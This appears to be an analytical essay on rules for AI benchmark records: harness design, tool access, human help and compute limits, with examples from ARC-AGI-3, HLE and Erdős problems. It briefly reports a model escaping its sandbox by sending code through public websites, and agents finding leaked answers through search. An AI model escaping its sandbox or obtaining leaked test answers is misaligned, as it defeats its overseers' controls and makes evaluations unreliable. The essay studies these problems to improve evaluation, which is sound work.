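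Many of the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores come from people who neither made the model nor run the benchmark. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to its own agent system, AVO, which it first used to write faster programs for its chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier work, and a supervisor program steps in when the agent seems stuck. With Claude Opus 5, AVO finished all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%. VISTA, another outside harness, had finished the same levels with the same model in 7,542 actions.

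In its subtitle, NVIDIA describes this as raising Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. Further down, it correctly warns readers not to treat the two numbers as a measurement of AVO's contribution. The 30.16% came from the semi-private games and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), from only one effort level, because the testing window was short. NVIDIA used a different task set, effort level and harness. TNW repeated the comparison without the warning, in the same article where it explained the error about Astra.

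Scores like NVIDIA's are common on the public games. ARC-AGI-3 scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* range from 5.2% to 100%. The entries' makers report these scores, and ARC Prize does not verify them. Several of the best entries have the model write a small program that simulates the game, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

Scores on public games are weak evidence for a harness, because its designer can study the games. ARC Prize submitted its own entry, apparently to make this point, with "maximum human intelligence" built into the harness, and it scored 95.3%. ARC Prize also reported results for an early harness that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few public games. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

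Still, outsiders' systems can do well on games that their designers have not seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. This score is lower than NVIDIA's but more impressive, because ARC Prize ranks competition entries on its fully private set and the winning systems can run offline, which excludes the big commercial models.

### How far the harness alone can move a score

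The cleanest measurements keep the model and the tasks the same. On ARC-AGI-3, two models allow this.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Schema | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 98.6% |

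The third row comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program. The row's score somewhat overstates Sol's performance, because the team reran any game that scored below 80, at higher effort, and kept the better result. For their other headline figure, 99%, the second attempt used a different model from the first. But reruns can hardly explain most of the gap between 13% and 95%.

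These effects are much larger than the 11% and 15% that Epoch AI found for 2025 models on SWE-bench Verified. This may be partly because forgetting hurts performance more in a long game with hidden rules than in most coding tasks.

### What MLPerf and SWE-bench do

MLCommons faces a similar problem with its MLPerf tests, which compare the speed of computer systems, because companies with different chips cannot all run identical code. Its rules for testing trained models therefore require each company in the Closed division to use a model equivalent to a reference version. A company may rearrange calculations, replace a function with a mathematically equivalent one and store numbers at lower precision. It may not retrain the model, remove non-zero weights or save answers to reuse later, and accuracy must stay within a set distance of the reference, often 1%. In the Open division, a company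 may retrain the model or use a different one, but it must report the accuracy.

MLPerf keeps the model fixed to compare the systems that run it, whereas a capability test should keep the system fixed to compare models. MLPerf's definition of equivalence is still useful to AI evaluators. A harness rule could permit any code that gives the model the same information at the same points. A developer could then use its newest interface and stay in the standard category, which would have settled the complaint about ARC Prize connecting to OpenAI through an older interface. Retained reasoning would still count as a difference because it gives the model more information.

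An evaluator could go further and define the standard by its function, letting every model keep its own reasoning from the current game, up to a fixed limit, by whatever method its developer provides. That would treat OpenAI's models more fairly than the Standard harness does. But it would also bring back reasoning that officials can't read and exclude any model whose developer offers no way to keep its reasoning.

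SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, has one list on which every model uses the same small program, mini-SWE-agent, to repair software by typing commands into a terminal. Other lists accept complete systems with any harness. This simpler arrangement has caused less argument than ARC Prize's, probably in part because of the harness's design. Coding models from every major developer get a lot of practice with a terminal, and mini-SWE-agent keeps every earlier step in the conversation. A minimal harness seems to work best when all the models are already familiar with the condition it imposes.

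### What a harness rule has to specify

A ratifying body should identify the harness by the exact version of its code and print that version beside the score. ARC Prize made its June rewrite in a public code repository, so a determined reader can find it, but the results list doesn't show that the models above and below a certain line received different instructions. The claim file should also contain the full text of the prompts, including anything that varies between developers, and the number of retries the harness allows after an invalid reply.

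The rule on memory has to specify where the memory may come from and when it must be empty. When Agno, which makes software for building agents, gave a small model notes written by a frontier model, the small model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42. On ARC Prize's community list, one entry carries what it has learned from each game into the next, and another starts with skills that its makers extracted from competition logs. For a record of how well a system learns an unfamiliar game, the memory should be empty at the start of each game, and only the system under test should write to it.

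The rule on context handling should set a limit and specify its unit, since character and token counts can differ by more than they do here. It should also specify what the harness does at the limit and whether private reasoning counts towards it. If the harness summarises old turns, the claimant should name the model that writes the summaries. Otherwise a developer could use a stronger model to write them and pass its conclusions to the model being tested without disclosing it.

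The body also has to know who chose the harness and which tasks they had seen when they chose it. Anyone may develop on public tasks, but before the body runs the harness on private ones, the claimant should submit a fixed version and any rule about reruns should be in writing. The claim file should list the other harnesses and effort levels that the claimant tried. A score from the best of twelve harnesses is weaker evidence than the same score from the only one tried, and an official can't tell which it is without that list.

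## Tools and human help during the attempt

Besides managing a model's memory, a harness can give the model tools, usually code execution, web search, retrieval from a chosen collection of documents, and access to other models. People can also help, for example by picking a problem the system is likely to solve or by throwing away its bad answers. Tools and human help can each change a score as much as switching models, so a claim file has to describe both.

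### What tools add

Code execution lets a model calculate exactly and test its guesses. Search gives it facts it never learned, and retrieval does the same from a preselected set of documents. A second model can supply missing knowledge or look for errors.

How much tools help depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives several scores both with and without tools. On ArXivMath, whose 49 questions come from recent mathematics papers, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. Anthropic ran each question four times, so the difference is five answers out of 196. Tools helped far more on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, where the model could crop the image and run code on it.

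| Model | Chartography without tools | Chartography with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 by 13 points without tools but by only 3.2 with them. The choice between the two matters little to someone who needs charts read and can supply the tools. A researcher studying models' visual perception would want the scores without tools, because measuring an image with a program is a different skill.

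Developers often publish scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of subjects. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, scored 25.4% without web access and 38.6% with it.

Help from another model is easier to overlook. Claude Fable 5 refuses some prompts for safety reasons, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer them in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 64.9 when Opus 4.8's answers counted. Its standing dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A product record should count the substitute answers if customers get them too, but a record in Fable 5's name alone should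 exclude them.

### Tools inside and outside the task

Some tools are part of the test. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require a model to search the web, so removing search would leave nothing to measure. In ARC-AGI-3, the model needs a way to press the game's buttons, which are the same ones human players get. ARC Prize counts pressing them as part of the task.

Anything beyond that, including code execution, extends the system, and ARC Prize leaves it off unless the test's published configuration file specifies otherwise. A reader who finds no mention of tools can safely assume there were none only because ARC Prize runs the tests itself.

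ARC Prize is stricter about web search because a model could leak a semi-private puzzle by typing it into a search engine, not because the model might find the answers online. Outside teams have more freedom when they submit a system for verification. They may use the internet and commercial services, but ARC Prize reads their code first and rarely verifies an entry that has to send data to a service it doesn't trust.

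### What Astra built in a code sandbox

ARC Prize has also tested GPT-6 Astra with tools, in a harness from Duke University called PRO-LONG. The harness, described in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lets the model read, write and search files, run shell commands, and run Python with only its standard library on each turn. It also logs every action and screen, and the model can search the log with its own programs.

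ARC Prize watched Astra write a new set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, simulated the rules and planned moves. In the maze game tu93, Astra began with a navigation program, maze_solver.py. It added combat_solver.py when it met guards and patrol_solver.py when it met moving patrols. It used sync_state.py to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox.

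ARC Prize calls this the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The scoring method gives another reason to keep such results apart. Because ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, a system with a working simulator can try thousands of routes through its own copy of the maze and pay only for the one it plays. (A model without code can also think for as long as it likes between moves, so the difference is one of degree, but it is a large one.)

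ARC Prize published no PRO-LONG score for Astra, so it is unclear how much the sandbox added to Astra's score. Fox and colleagues tested older models on the public games, where GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4%. ARC Prize's official 0.4% for GPT-5.5 came from different games and a different harness, so comparing the two GPT-5.5 scores doesn't show how much code execution added. The paper's main result doesn't isolate that effect either. PRO-LONG beat a plain coding agent by 18 points on average, but both could run code, and only PRO-LONG had the log. The closest evidence is that scores rose steadily as the researchers gave the models more powerful ways to search the log, ending with code.

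It also matters who wrote the tools. Astra wrote maze_solver.py during the attempt. If OpenAI's engineers had put the same file in the sandbox beforehand, they would have given Astra their own understanding of the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports that Tufa Labs, whose system led the competition at the end of June, gave a small open model a live Python session and found that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse. A record body could allow an empty Python session and ask claimants to submit any task-specific code they wrote in advance. Tufa's result suggests that good systems would lose little under this rule.

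### Tools that can reach the answers

A search tool that helps a model research a question can also find a page with that question and its answer. Wang and colleagues looked for this on six medical benchmarks, using Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that searches the web over many turns. They separated three degrees of leakage:

- The search results point to the benchmark itself, such as a page that hosts its data.
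- The agent opens a page containing the question or its source, but not the answer.
- The agent opens a page containing both the question and the answer.

Only the last reliably helped. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the agent had the right answer in under 8% of such cases before the leak and in about 90% afterwards. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because turns with no answer yet counted as wrong. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

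The effect on scores is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated results on 149 medical questions from HLE by up to 4%. That seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where no benchmark-related page came up, 20.8%. But those questions may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 percentage points.

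Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. It could evidently have answered most of the 60 without those pages, so an evaluator who discarded all 60 questions would be overcorrecting.

Restricting search to reputable sources doesn't solve the leakage problem either. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

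Anthropic has published corrections for leaks of this sort. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company blocked websites known to discuss HLE and had another Claude model read every transcript for signs of a leaked answer. The company then checked the flagged cases by hand and marked the confirmed ones as wrong. A better detector found more cases after publication.

| Test | Newly found cases | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
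|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE with tools | 3 | Corrected the score | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 3 | Marked all three wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again | 86.81% | 86.57% |

In the last row, the system got eight of the 11 questions right without the leaks. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. Rerunning the questions is fairer to the system, since finding a leaked answer doesn't prove that it couldn't have worked the answer out. Marking them wrong takes less work and gives developers more reason to prevent leaks.

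These corrections are tiny, but they depend on how many leaks the detector catches. Wang and colleagues' detector missed about one in six on the dataset where they could measure this. Anthropic also rechecked only its best single-agent BrowseComp result, so its lower results may still be slightly too high. But it published the old and new numbers with dates and reasons, and any record body should do the same.

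By September 2026, Anthropic had found a problem with the tool for fetching web pages in its HLE setup. In internal testing, a model that could make up its own web addresses was able to send code through public websites, run it outside the sandbox and make arbitrary web requests. Anthropic now lets the tool open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

A tool's name is a poor guide to what a system can do with it, so a record body would do better to sort tool access by what the system can reach. Three levels would probably be enough: no tools beyond those in the task, tools without a network connection, and tools with one. Claims at the connected level would need a list of blocked sites and a full log of searches and visited pages. Wang and colleagues would go further and make every agent search the same isolated collection of documents. That would be a good test under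 equal conditions, but it would not measure how well a system copes with the live web.

### Help from people

Human helpers can do most of what tools do, and their help leaves fewer logs. The best-documented examples come from mathematics. Paul Erdős left well over a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a public website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* follows Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends who began giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

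The first human contribution was choosing the problems. If people try a system on many problems and announce only the one it solves, readers can't tell how often it fails. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team avoided this by reporting that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems, a success rate of about 2.5%.

Barreto and Price also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make a problem sound easier than it was. Such a prompt could affect whether the model solved the problem, even though it contains no mathematics and so isn't a hint in the usual sense.

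Then somebody has to select among the outputs. Price would give a proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot, ask it to find mistakes, and repeat this until he had something that looked workable. AI companies have written harnesses that automate this process. The mathematical result may be the same, but the automated version is better evidence for a record because an official can run it again. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions. In this one respect, that makes the results more convincing, because a skilled mathematician could have steered the model towards a proof without noticing.

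Repair is the most serious kind of help, because a person who fixes a gap in a proof has supplied part of the answer. Someone who checks a finished proof supplies none of it, as long as they only accept or reject the proof. When mathematicians simplify an AI's proof after publication, the record should be for the original version.

### The Erdős wiki as a category system

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems and sorts them by how much people were involved. Early in 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* cited the wiki in reporting that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October. In most cases, the AI had found an old solution in the literature. In many others, it had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least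 two, it had produced an original proof with little human input.

The wiki classifies each AI contribution after the event, much as the FAI classifies an aeroplane by the engines its pilot used. Otherwise, many readers who saw a truthful headline saying that AI had helped to settle 100 problems would have pictured 100 original proofs.

A result can change class when someone finds an old paper that already contains it. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 and said he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. This didn't change what the AI had done, but the result no longer counted as new. Records should therefore list human involvement and novelty separately, and the novelty entry should stay provisional for a while.

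The wiki also has to rely on what people say they did. That is tolerable for a public list, but for a record, the body needs a cutoff for human help that it can check. The simplest cutoff is the start of the attempt. The claimant submits the list of problems and the prompts beforehand, and nobody sends the system another message until it finishes. Results with later human input could still go in the log, with the messages attached.

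### When an aid needs its own list

Parachuting has an example of how to treat an aid. In October 2012, the Austrian skydiver Felix Baumgartner jumped from a balloon capsule 38,969.4 metres above New Mexico without a drogue, a small parachute that keeps a falling skydiver stable. He spent part of the descent in what FAI's *10-year anniversary of Baumgartner's jump from the edge of space* calls a "violent spin". In October 2014, the American Alan Eustace jumped from higher up with a drogue. The anniversary page and FAI's *Yet to be beaten* (2024) give the resulting records.

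| Record | Without drogue | With drogue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum vertical speed | Baumgartner, 1,357.6 km/h | Eustace, 1,320 km/h |
| Distance of fall | Baumgartner, 36,402.6 m | Eustace, 37,623 m |
| Exit altitude | No separate list | No separate list |

Eustace fell about 1,220 metres further than Baumgartner, but he used a drogue, so Baumgartner kept the distance record for a fall without one. Exit altitude has a single category, and Eustace took that record from Baumgartner. The FAI presumably saw no need to divide the category because a drogue has no effect until the jumper has left the balloon.

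An AI record body could apply the same test and keep a separate list for records set with an aid only where the aid can affect the result. Tools made little difference to Mythos 5.1 on ArXivMath, so one list with the tools logged might be enough there. On Chartography, rankings in a combined list would mostly reflect whether tools were switched on.

The FAI also puts the condition in the name of the record. Baumgartner's record is for "Maximum Vertical Speed without drogue", and FAI's *Felix Baumgartner's preliminary World Records claim received* shows that the claim included those words before ratification. Anyone who quotes the full name also states the condition. "HLE with connected tools" would work the same way.

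### A short declaration form

A form for recording tools and human help can fit on one page. The example below is for Erdős Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve it by 4 January 2026. The answers on the form come from Quanta Magazine's account.

| Question | Erdős Problem 728 |
|---|---|
| What tools could the system use, and at which level of access? | Not stated |
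| Could a tool reach the answer? | Nobody could find an earlier proof |
| Which other models took part? | Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, certified the logic, and ChatGPT wrote up the result |
| Who chose the task, and from how many? | Barreto and Price, who worked in batches; number not stated |
| What prompts and hints did people give? | The pair usually made problems sound easier than they were; exact text not stated |
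| How many outputs were there, and who selected among them? | Not stated |
| Did anyone repair the answer? | No repair mentioned |

A magazine article doesn't have to answer these questions, but a claimant would. The most important missing details are how many problems the pair tried and whether the model could search the web. Without the number of problems tried, the result shows that the system could solve this problem, but not how often it solves similar ones. If a claimant doesn't say whether the system had connected tools, the body should assume that it did. ARC Prize can assume the opposite because it controls the test, but a body that receives outside claims would then be rewarding claimants for not disclosing tools.

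## Compute limits and classes

Two systems with the same model, harness and tools can get very different scores if one uses a hundred times more compute during the attempt. A record body has to decide whether to limit compute, which unit to measure it in, and what to do with a run that exceeds the limit.

### How extra compute raises a score

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of processing for each token, so the simplest way to apply more computation to a problem is to let the model write more before it answers. It can use the extra text to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, though not all of it helps. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on it.

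A system can also make many attempts at a problem. This works best when there is a way to recognise a right answer, such as a program that checks proofs. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100.

Without a checker, the system can use voting, which means answering several times and choosing the most common answer. If it is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of 11 independent attempts will be right about 75% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 25%. Attempts by one model also tend to share the same mistakes, so real gains are usually smaller.

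Parallel agents can combine these methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system in which several agents write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces. A further stage then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Running the agents at the same time shortens the wait but does not reduce the total amount of processing.

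Higher scores can be expensive. The company Poetiq wrote a harness that makes a model refine its answers repeatedly. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, where a system has to infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. According to Chollet and colleagues, the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much.

### What to count

ARC Prize limits spending, which outsiders can easily understand and which puts large and small models on one scale. But prices change. Suppose output tokens cost $50 per million and the price halves every year. A $10,000 limit buys 200 million tokens at first and 1.6 billion after three years, which is eight times as many in nominally the same class. To hold the number of tokens steady, the body would have to cut the limit to $1,250 over those three years.

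Real prices don't fall this smoothly. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its top models from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), so a fixed budget bought 25% more tokens. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra's prices at 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so switching from Sol to Astra meant 60% fewer tokens for the same budget. A body could review the limit every year and put the year in the name of the class, so that a 2029 result doesn't silently replace one from 2026.

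A system that isn't on sale has no retail price. TNW reports that OpenAI raised Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra's launch. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

Counting tokens avoids the problem of prices, but a token from a large model takes more processing than one from a small model, and developers divide text into tokens differently. The choice between tokens and money can also change which model wins. On Artificial Analysis' general index, Astra and Sol had the same score at maximum effort. Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens but cost 75% more per task, so it would beat Sol only if the comparison counted tokens rather than money.

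Claimants can also move work outside the count. The small model that Agno tested used 195,000 output tokens per game on its own and 65,000 with notes from a stronger model. The lower figure excludes the tokens the stronger model had already spent learning the games.

Arithmetic operations are a more direct measure of compute, but an evaluator can count them reliably only if it controls the machine. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest unrelated to ARC Prize, supplied a program called flopscope to count each entry's operations. At first, entrants could calculate outside flopscope, and the organisers counted the time this took against their budget. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a ban on such calculations and allowed only 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. Entrants could still bring tables of precomputed results, so the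 budget did not cover work done beforehand.

The organisers of the TOP500 list of supercomputers also have to account for operations that may not be equivalent. They rank machines by how fast each solves a large set of linear equations. For n equations, they credit a machine with about (2/3)n³ operations and divide by the time taken. They require a standard method and 64-bit arithmetic. They exclude Strassen's method, a mathematical shortcut, because a machine using it would get credit for operations it never performed. The rules also bar entrants from solving the equations at lower precision and then refining the answer, though a separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, permits mixed precision.

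AI evaluators should copy the exact definition but probably not the ban. Frieder used three-bit numbers for parts of a 176-billion-parameter model to make it run on the contest's hardware. Requiring high precision would prohibit the kind of efficiency that a compute class is meant to reward.

Time matters to users more directly. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But a claimant can buy speed. Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. A time limit therefore restricts compute only when everyone uses the same hardware.

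A limit on attempts depends on what counts as an attempt. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 accept two answers for each test grid, but a system can generate a thousand candidates before choosing which two to submit. Zeng and colleagues reran weak games with a stronger model or setting. A claimant could call the whole procedure one attempt, so the rule would have to count every run.

Energy has a similar boundary problem. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but estimates that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so a claim that AI plays more cheaply than people depends heavily on which figure it uses. An evaluator can meter its own computer, but not a commercial server shared by many customers. As chips become more efficient, a fixed energy limit permits more computing.

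Money is the most practical unit for commercial models, as long as the claim file includes token counts and the date of the prices. Hours on specified hardware work better for models that the body can run itself. ARC Prize used both units in a 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, which allowed either less than $1,000 of calls to commercial models within eight hours or eight hours on one RTX 5090 graphics card.

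These allowances were very unequal. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a run that took about an hour and a half on the same type of card and cost 67 cents. At that rate, eight hours would cost about $3.60, so entrants using commercial models could spend nearly 300 times as much. Results from the two routes therefore belong in separate classes.

### ARC Prize's two limits

Since 2024, ARC Prize has separated results produced under tight limits from more expensive ones. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that someone with a data centre and no compute limit could solve the original puzzles by brute force, searching through possible programs until one fits. ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, therefore restricted hardware and internet access. A second leaderboard allowed commercial models and capped costs at $10,000.

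ARC Prize still limits each run on its semi-private tasks to $10,000, calculated from public retail prices rather than the provider's own expenses. Outside teams that submit a system for verification have the same spending limit and must finish within 12 hours. A submission may rent outside computers, so a hundred of them could do 1,200 machine-hours of work within the time limit.

The Kaggle contest has much stricter compute limits. In 2026, Frieder had four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours on ARC-AGI-2, and one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's June leaderboard notes list a contest budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. A $10,000 budget for the same number of tasks would allow about $83 each, 200 times as much.

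The tight limit has been useful because it shows how quickly cheap systems are catching up, and most of this progress would not appear in the results of the expensive class. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. Faisal reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25%, within five points of the best commercial result on ARC Prize's list. This gap is approximate because the contest uses the fully private tasks, while the list uses the semi-private ones.

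### Astra's runs above the cap

ARC Prize sets a $10,000 limit and states that "No single semi-private evaluation run can exceed this amount," but all 12 runs it published for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost more.

| Reasoning effort | Cost with Standard harness | Cost with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | $40,705 | $18,817 |
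| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | $49,791 | $23,457 |

ARC Prize's announcement gives these costs without mentioning the cap. The testing policy contains no exception for Astra, and the September leaderboard notes still say that only systems costing less than $10,000 appear there.

In June, ARC Prize noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded the $10,000 budget on ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games, and it promised a hard maximum for each game. Dividing the budget equally would allow about $182 per game. If the set was still the same size in September, Astra's cheapest run averaged $315 per game and its most expensive averaged $905. ARC Prize's guide to the testing software does not mention a maximum.

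ARC Prize may have decided that the result was worth the money. That would be reasonable, since stopping Astra at $10,000 would have hidden much of what it could do. But ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as wrong, so a model held to the limit could score lower than one allowed to exceed it. Readers can't see the difference in spending on its results list, which has no cost column. ARC Prize should either enforce the limit or label the results that exceeded it.

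The effort settings would not have made a better boundary. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, and in the Standard harness it also scored best. A likely reason is that a model that thinks less before each move makes more moves, and the harness resends the game's history with every move.

On ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles, Opus 4.8 instead cost less at low effort ($0.67 per task) than at maximum ($2.33), according to ARC Prize. A "low effort" class would contain cheap runs on one benchmark and expensive runs on another, so class boundaries should depend on what each run actually used.

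### What happened to the o3 preview

ARC Prize handled an earlier expensive result differently, by reporting it separately from the score achieved within the cost limit. In December 2024, it tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% in a run that used about 172 times as much compute. Separate reporting let readers see how o3 performed with and without the limit.

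OpenAI had not published a price for the preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first estimated around $3,000 per task for the high-compute version, then raised this to possibly $30,000. At the higher estimate, 100 tasks would cost $3 million. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reports that when ARC Prize updated its chart in 2025, it left off the high-compute result because of the $10,000 rule. ARC Prize lists Astra's results, although they also broke that rule.

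The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, so outsiders could not settle the question by paying to repeat the run. By June 2026, Opus 4.8 at low effort had scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per task, about 1/45,000 of the $30,000 estimate and about 1/4,500 of the original estimate.

Cheaper reasoning may not explain the whole fall. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code without being told the code or the benchmark's name. Newer models have probably seen a lot of ARC material in training, which would let them solve the puzzles with less work. The expensive o3 result was still a useful early sign of what cheap models would soon be able to do, so a body should keep such results in its open category.

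### Classes, curves and cheapest runs

A fixed class gives the simplest kind of record, the best score within a limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* also set a target of 85% within the Kaggle limits. A fixed class works well there because the organiser supplies the hardware and can stop the run. It works less well for commercial models, because the final bill may be known only after the run. Fixed classes also encourage claimants to use the whole budget, even when the second half adds almost nothing to the score.

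Plotting score against cost shows how much extra spending raises the score. On ARC-AGI-1, Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% for $0.67 per task, 91.5% for $0.91, 92.0% for $1.04 and 92.5% for $2.33. Gaining the last half-point more than doubled the cost. ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis both publish such plots.

The best trade-offs on such a plot form the Pareto frontier. A run belongs on it if no other run does at least as well on both score and cost and better on one of them. Among Astra's Provider Adapter runs, only maximum effort (98.6% for $17,332) and high effort (99.9% for $18,817) are on the frontier, and among its Standard harness runs, only maximum effort is on it. The drawback for a record body is that a frontier can have many points and no single winner, and a new point between two old ones may be of little interest.

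The other design fixes the score and gives the record to the cheapest run that reaches it. This is especially useful once a benchmark is nearly solved. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so nobody can beat its score, but developers could compete for years to reach 95% more cheaply.

Some researchers already present their results in this form. Vakde reports 44% on ARC-AGI-1 for 67 cents. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 per task, using a program with no neural network. Case and Danger call the program over 5,000 times cheaper than leading 2025 contest entries, although those entries were scored on private tasks.

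The Sort Benchmark, a competition for sorting data, has used several of these units. Its MinuteSort contest rewards sorting the most data in a minute, JouleSort using the least energy to sort a set amount, and CloudSort the lowest cost of sorting 100 terabytes on rented computers. The CloudSort record fell from $144 in 2016 to $97 in 2022. Cheaper cloud computing can lower such a record without any improvement in the software, and a price cut would do the same to a cost record for AI. A body should therefore refuse a new record when only the price of the run has changed.

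The Sort Benchmark also divides entries into two categories. A Daytona program has to be a general-purpose sorter, while an Indy program only has to handle the benchmark's own format, 100-byte records with 10-byte keys. Specialised programs can save work by leaving out everything the test doesn't require. Lists of the cheapest AI runs need a similar division, or a small puzzle solver could make every general-purpose model look wasteful.

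For an equal-conditions list, a fixed compute limit is still the best choice, preferably on hardware that the body controls. On the open list, the body should publish the full curve of score against compute and ratify the highest score, however much compute it took. Once several systems have passed a useful threshold score, the body can add a record for the run that passes it with the least compute. This needs only one or two ratified lists, and readers can still see the trade-off between score and compute.

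### Training compute

All these limits apply to the attempt, but a developer can reduce the compute an attempt needs by training the model more beforehand. ARC Prize does not limit the compute or money used for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data. Without this exemption, its $10,000 cap would exclude almost every commercial model.

Counting a share of the training compute toward each attempt would require knowing the total training compute and how many times people will use the model. Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to check the total, and nobody knows the number of uses in advance. A record body should log the developer's figure for training compute, mark it as unverified, and not use it to separate classes.

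Contest entries have the same problem on a smaller scale. Frieder trained some weights by reinforcement learning before submitting them, though not on the test games. Kaggle's time limit applied to running those weights but not to training them.

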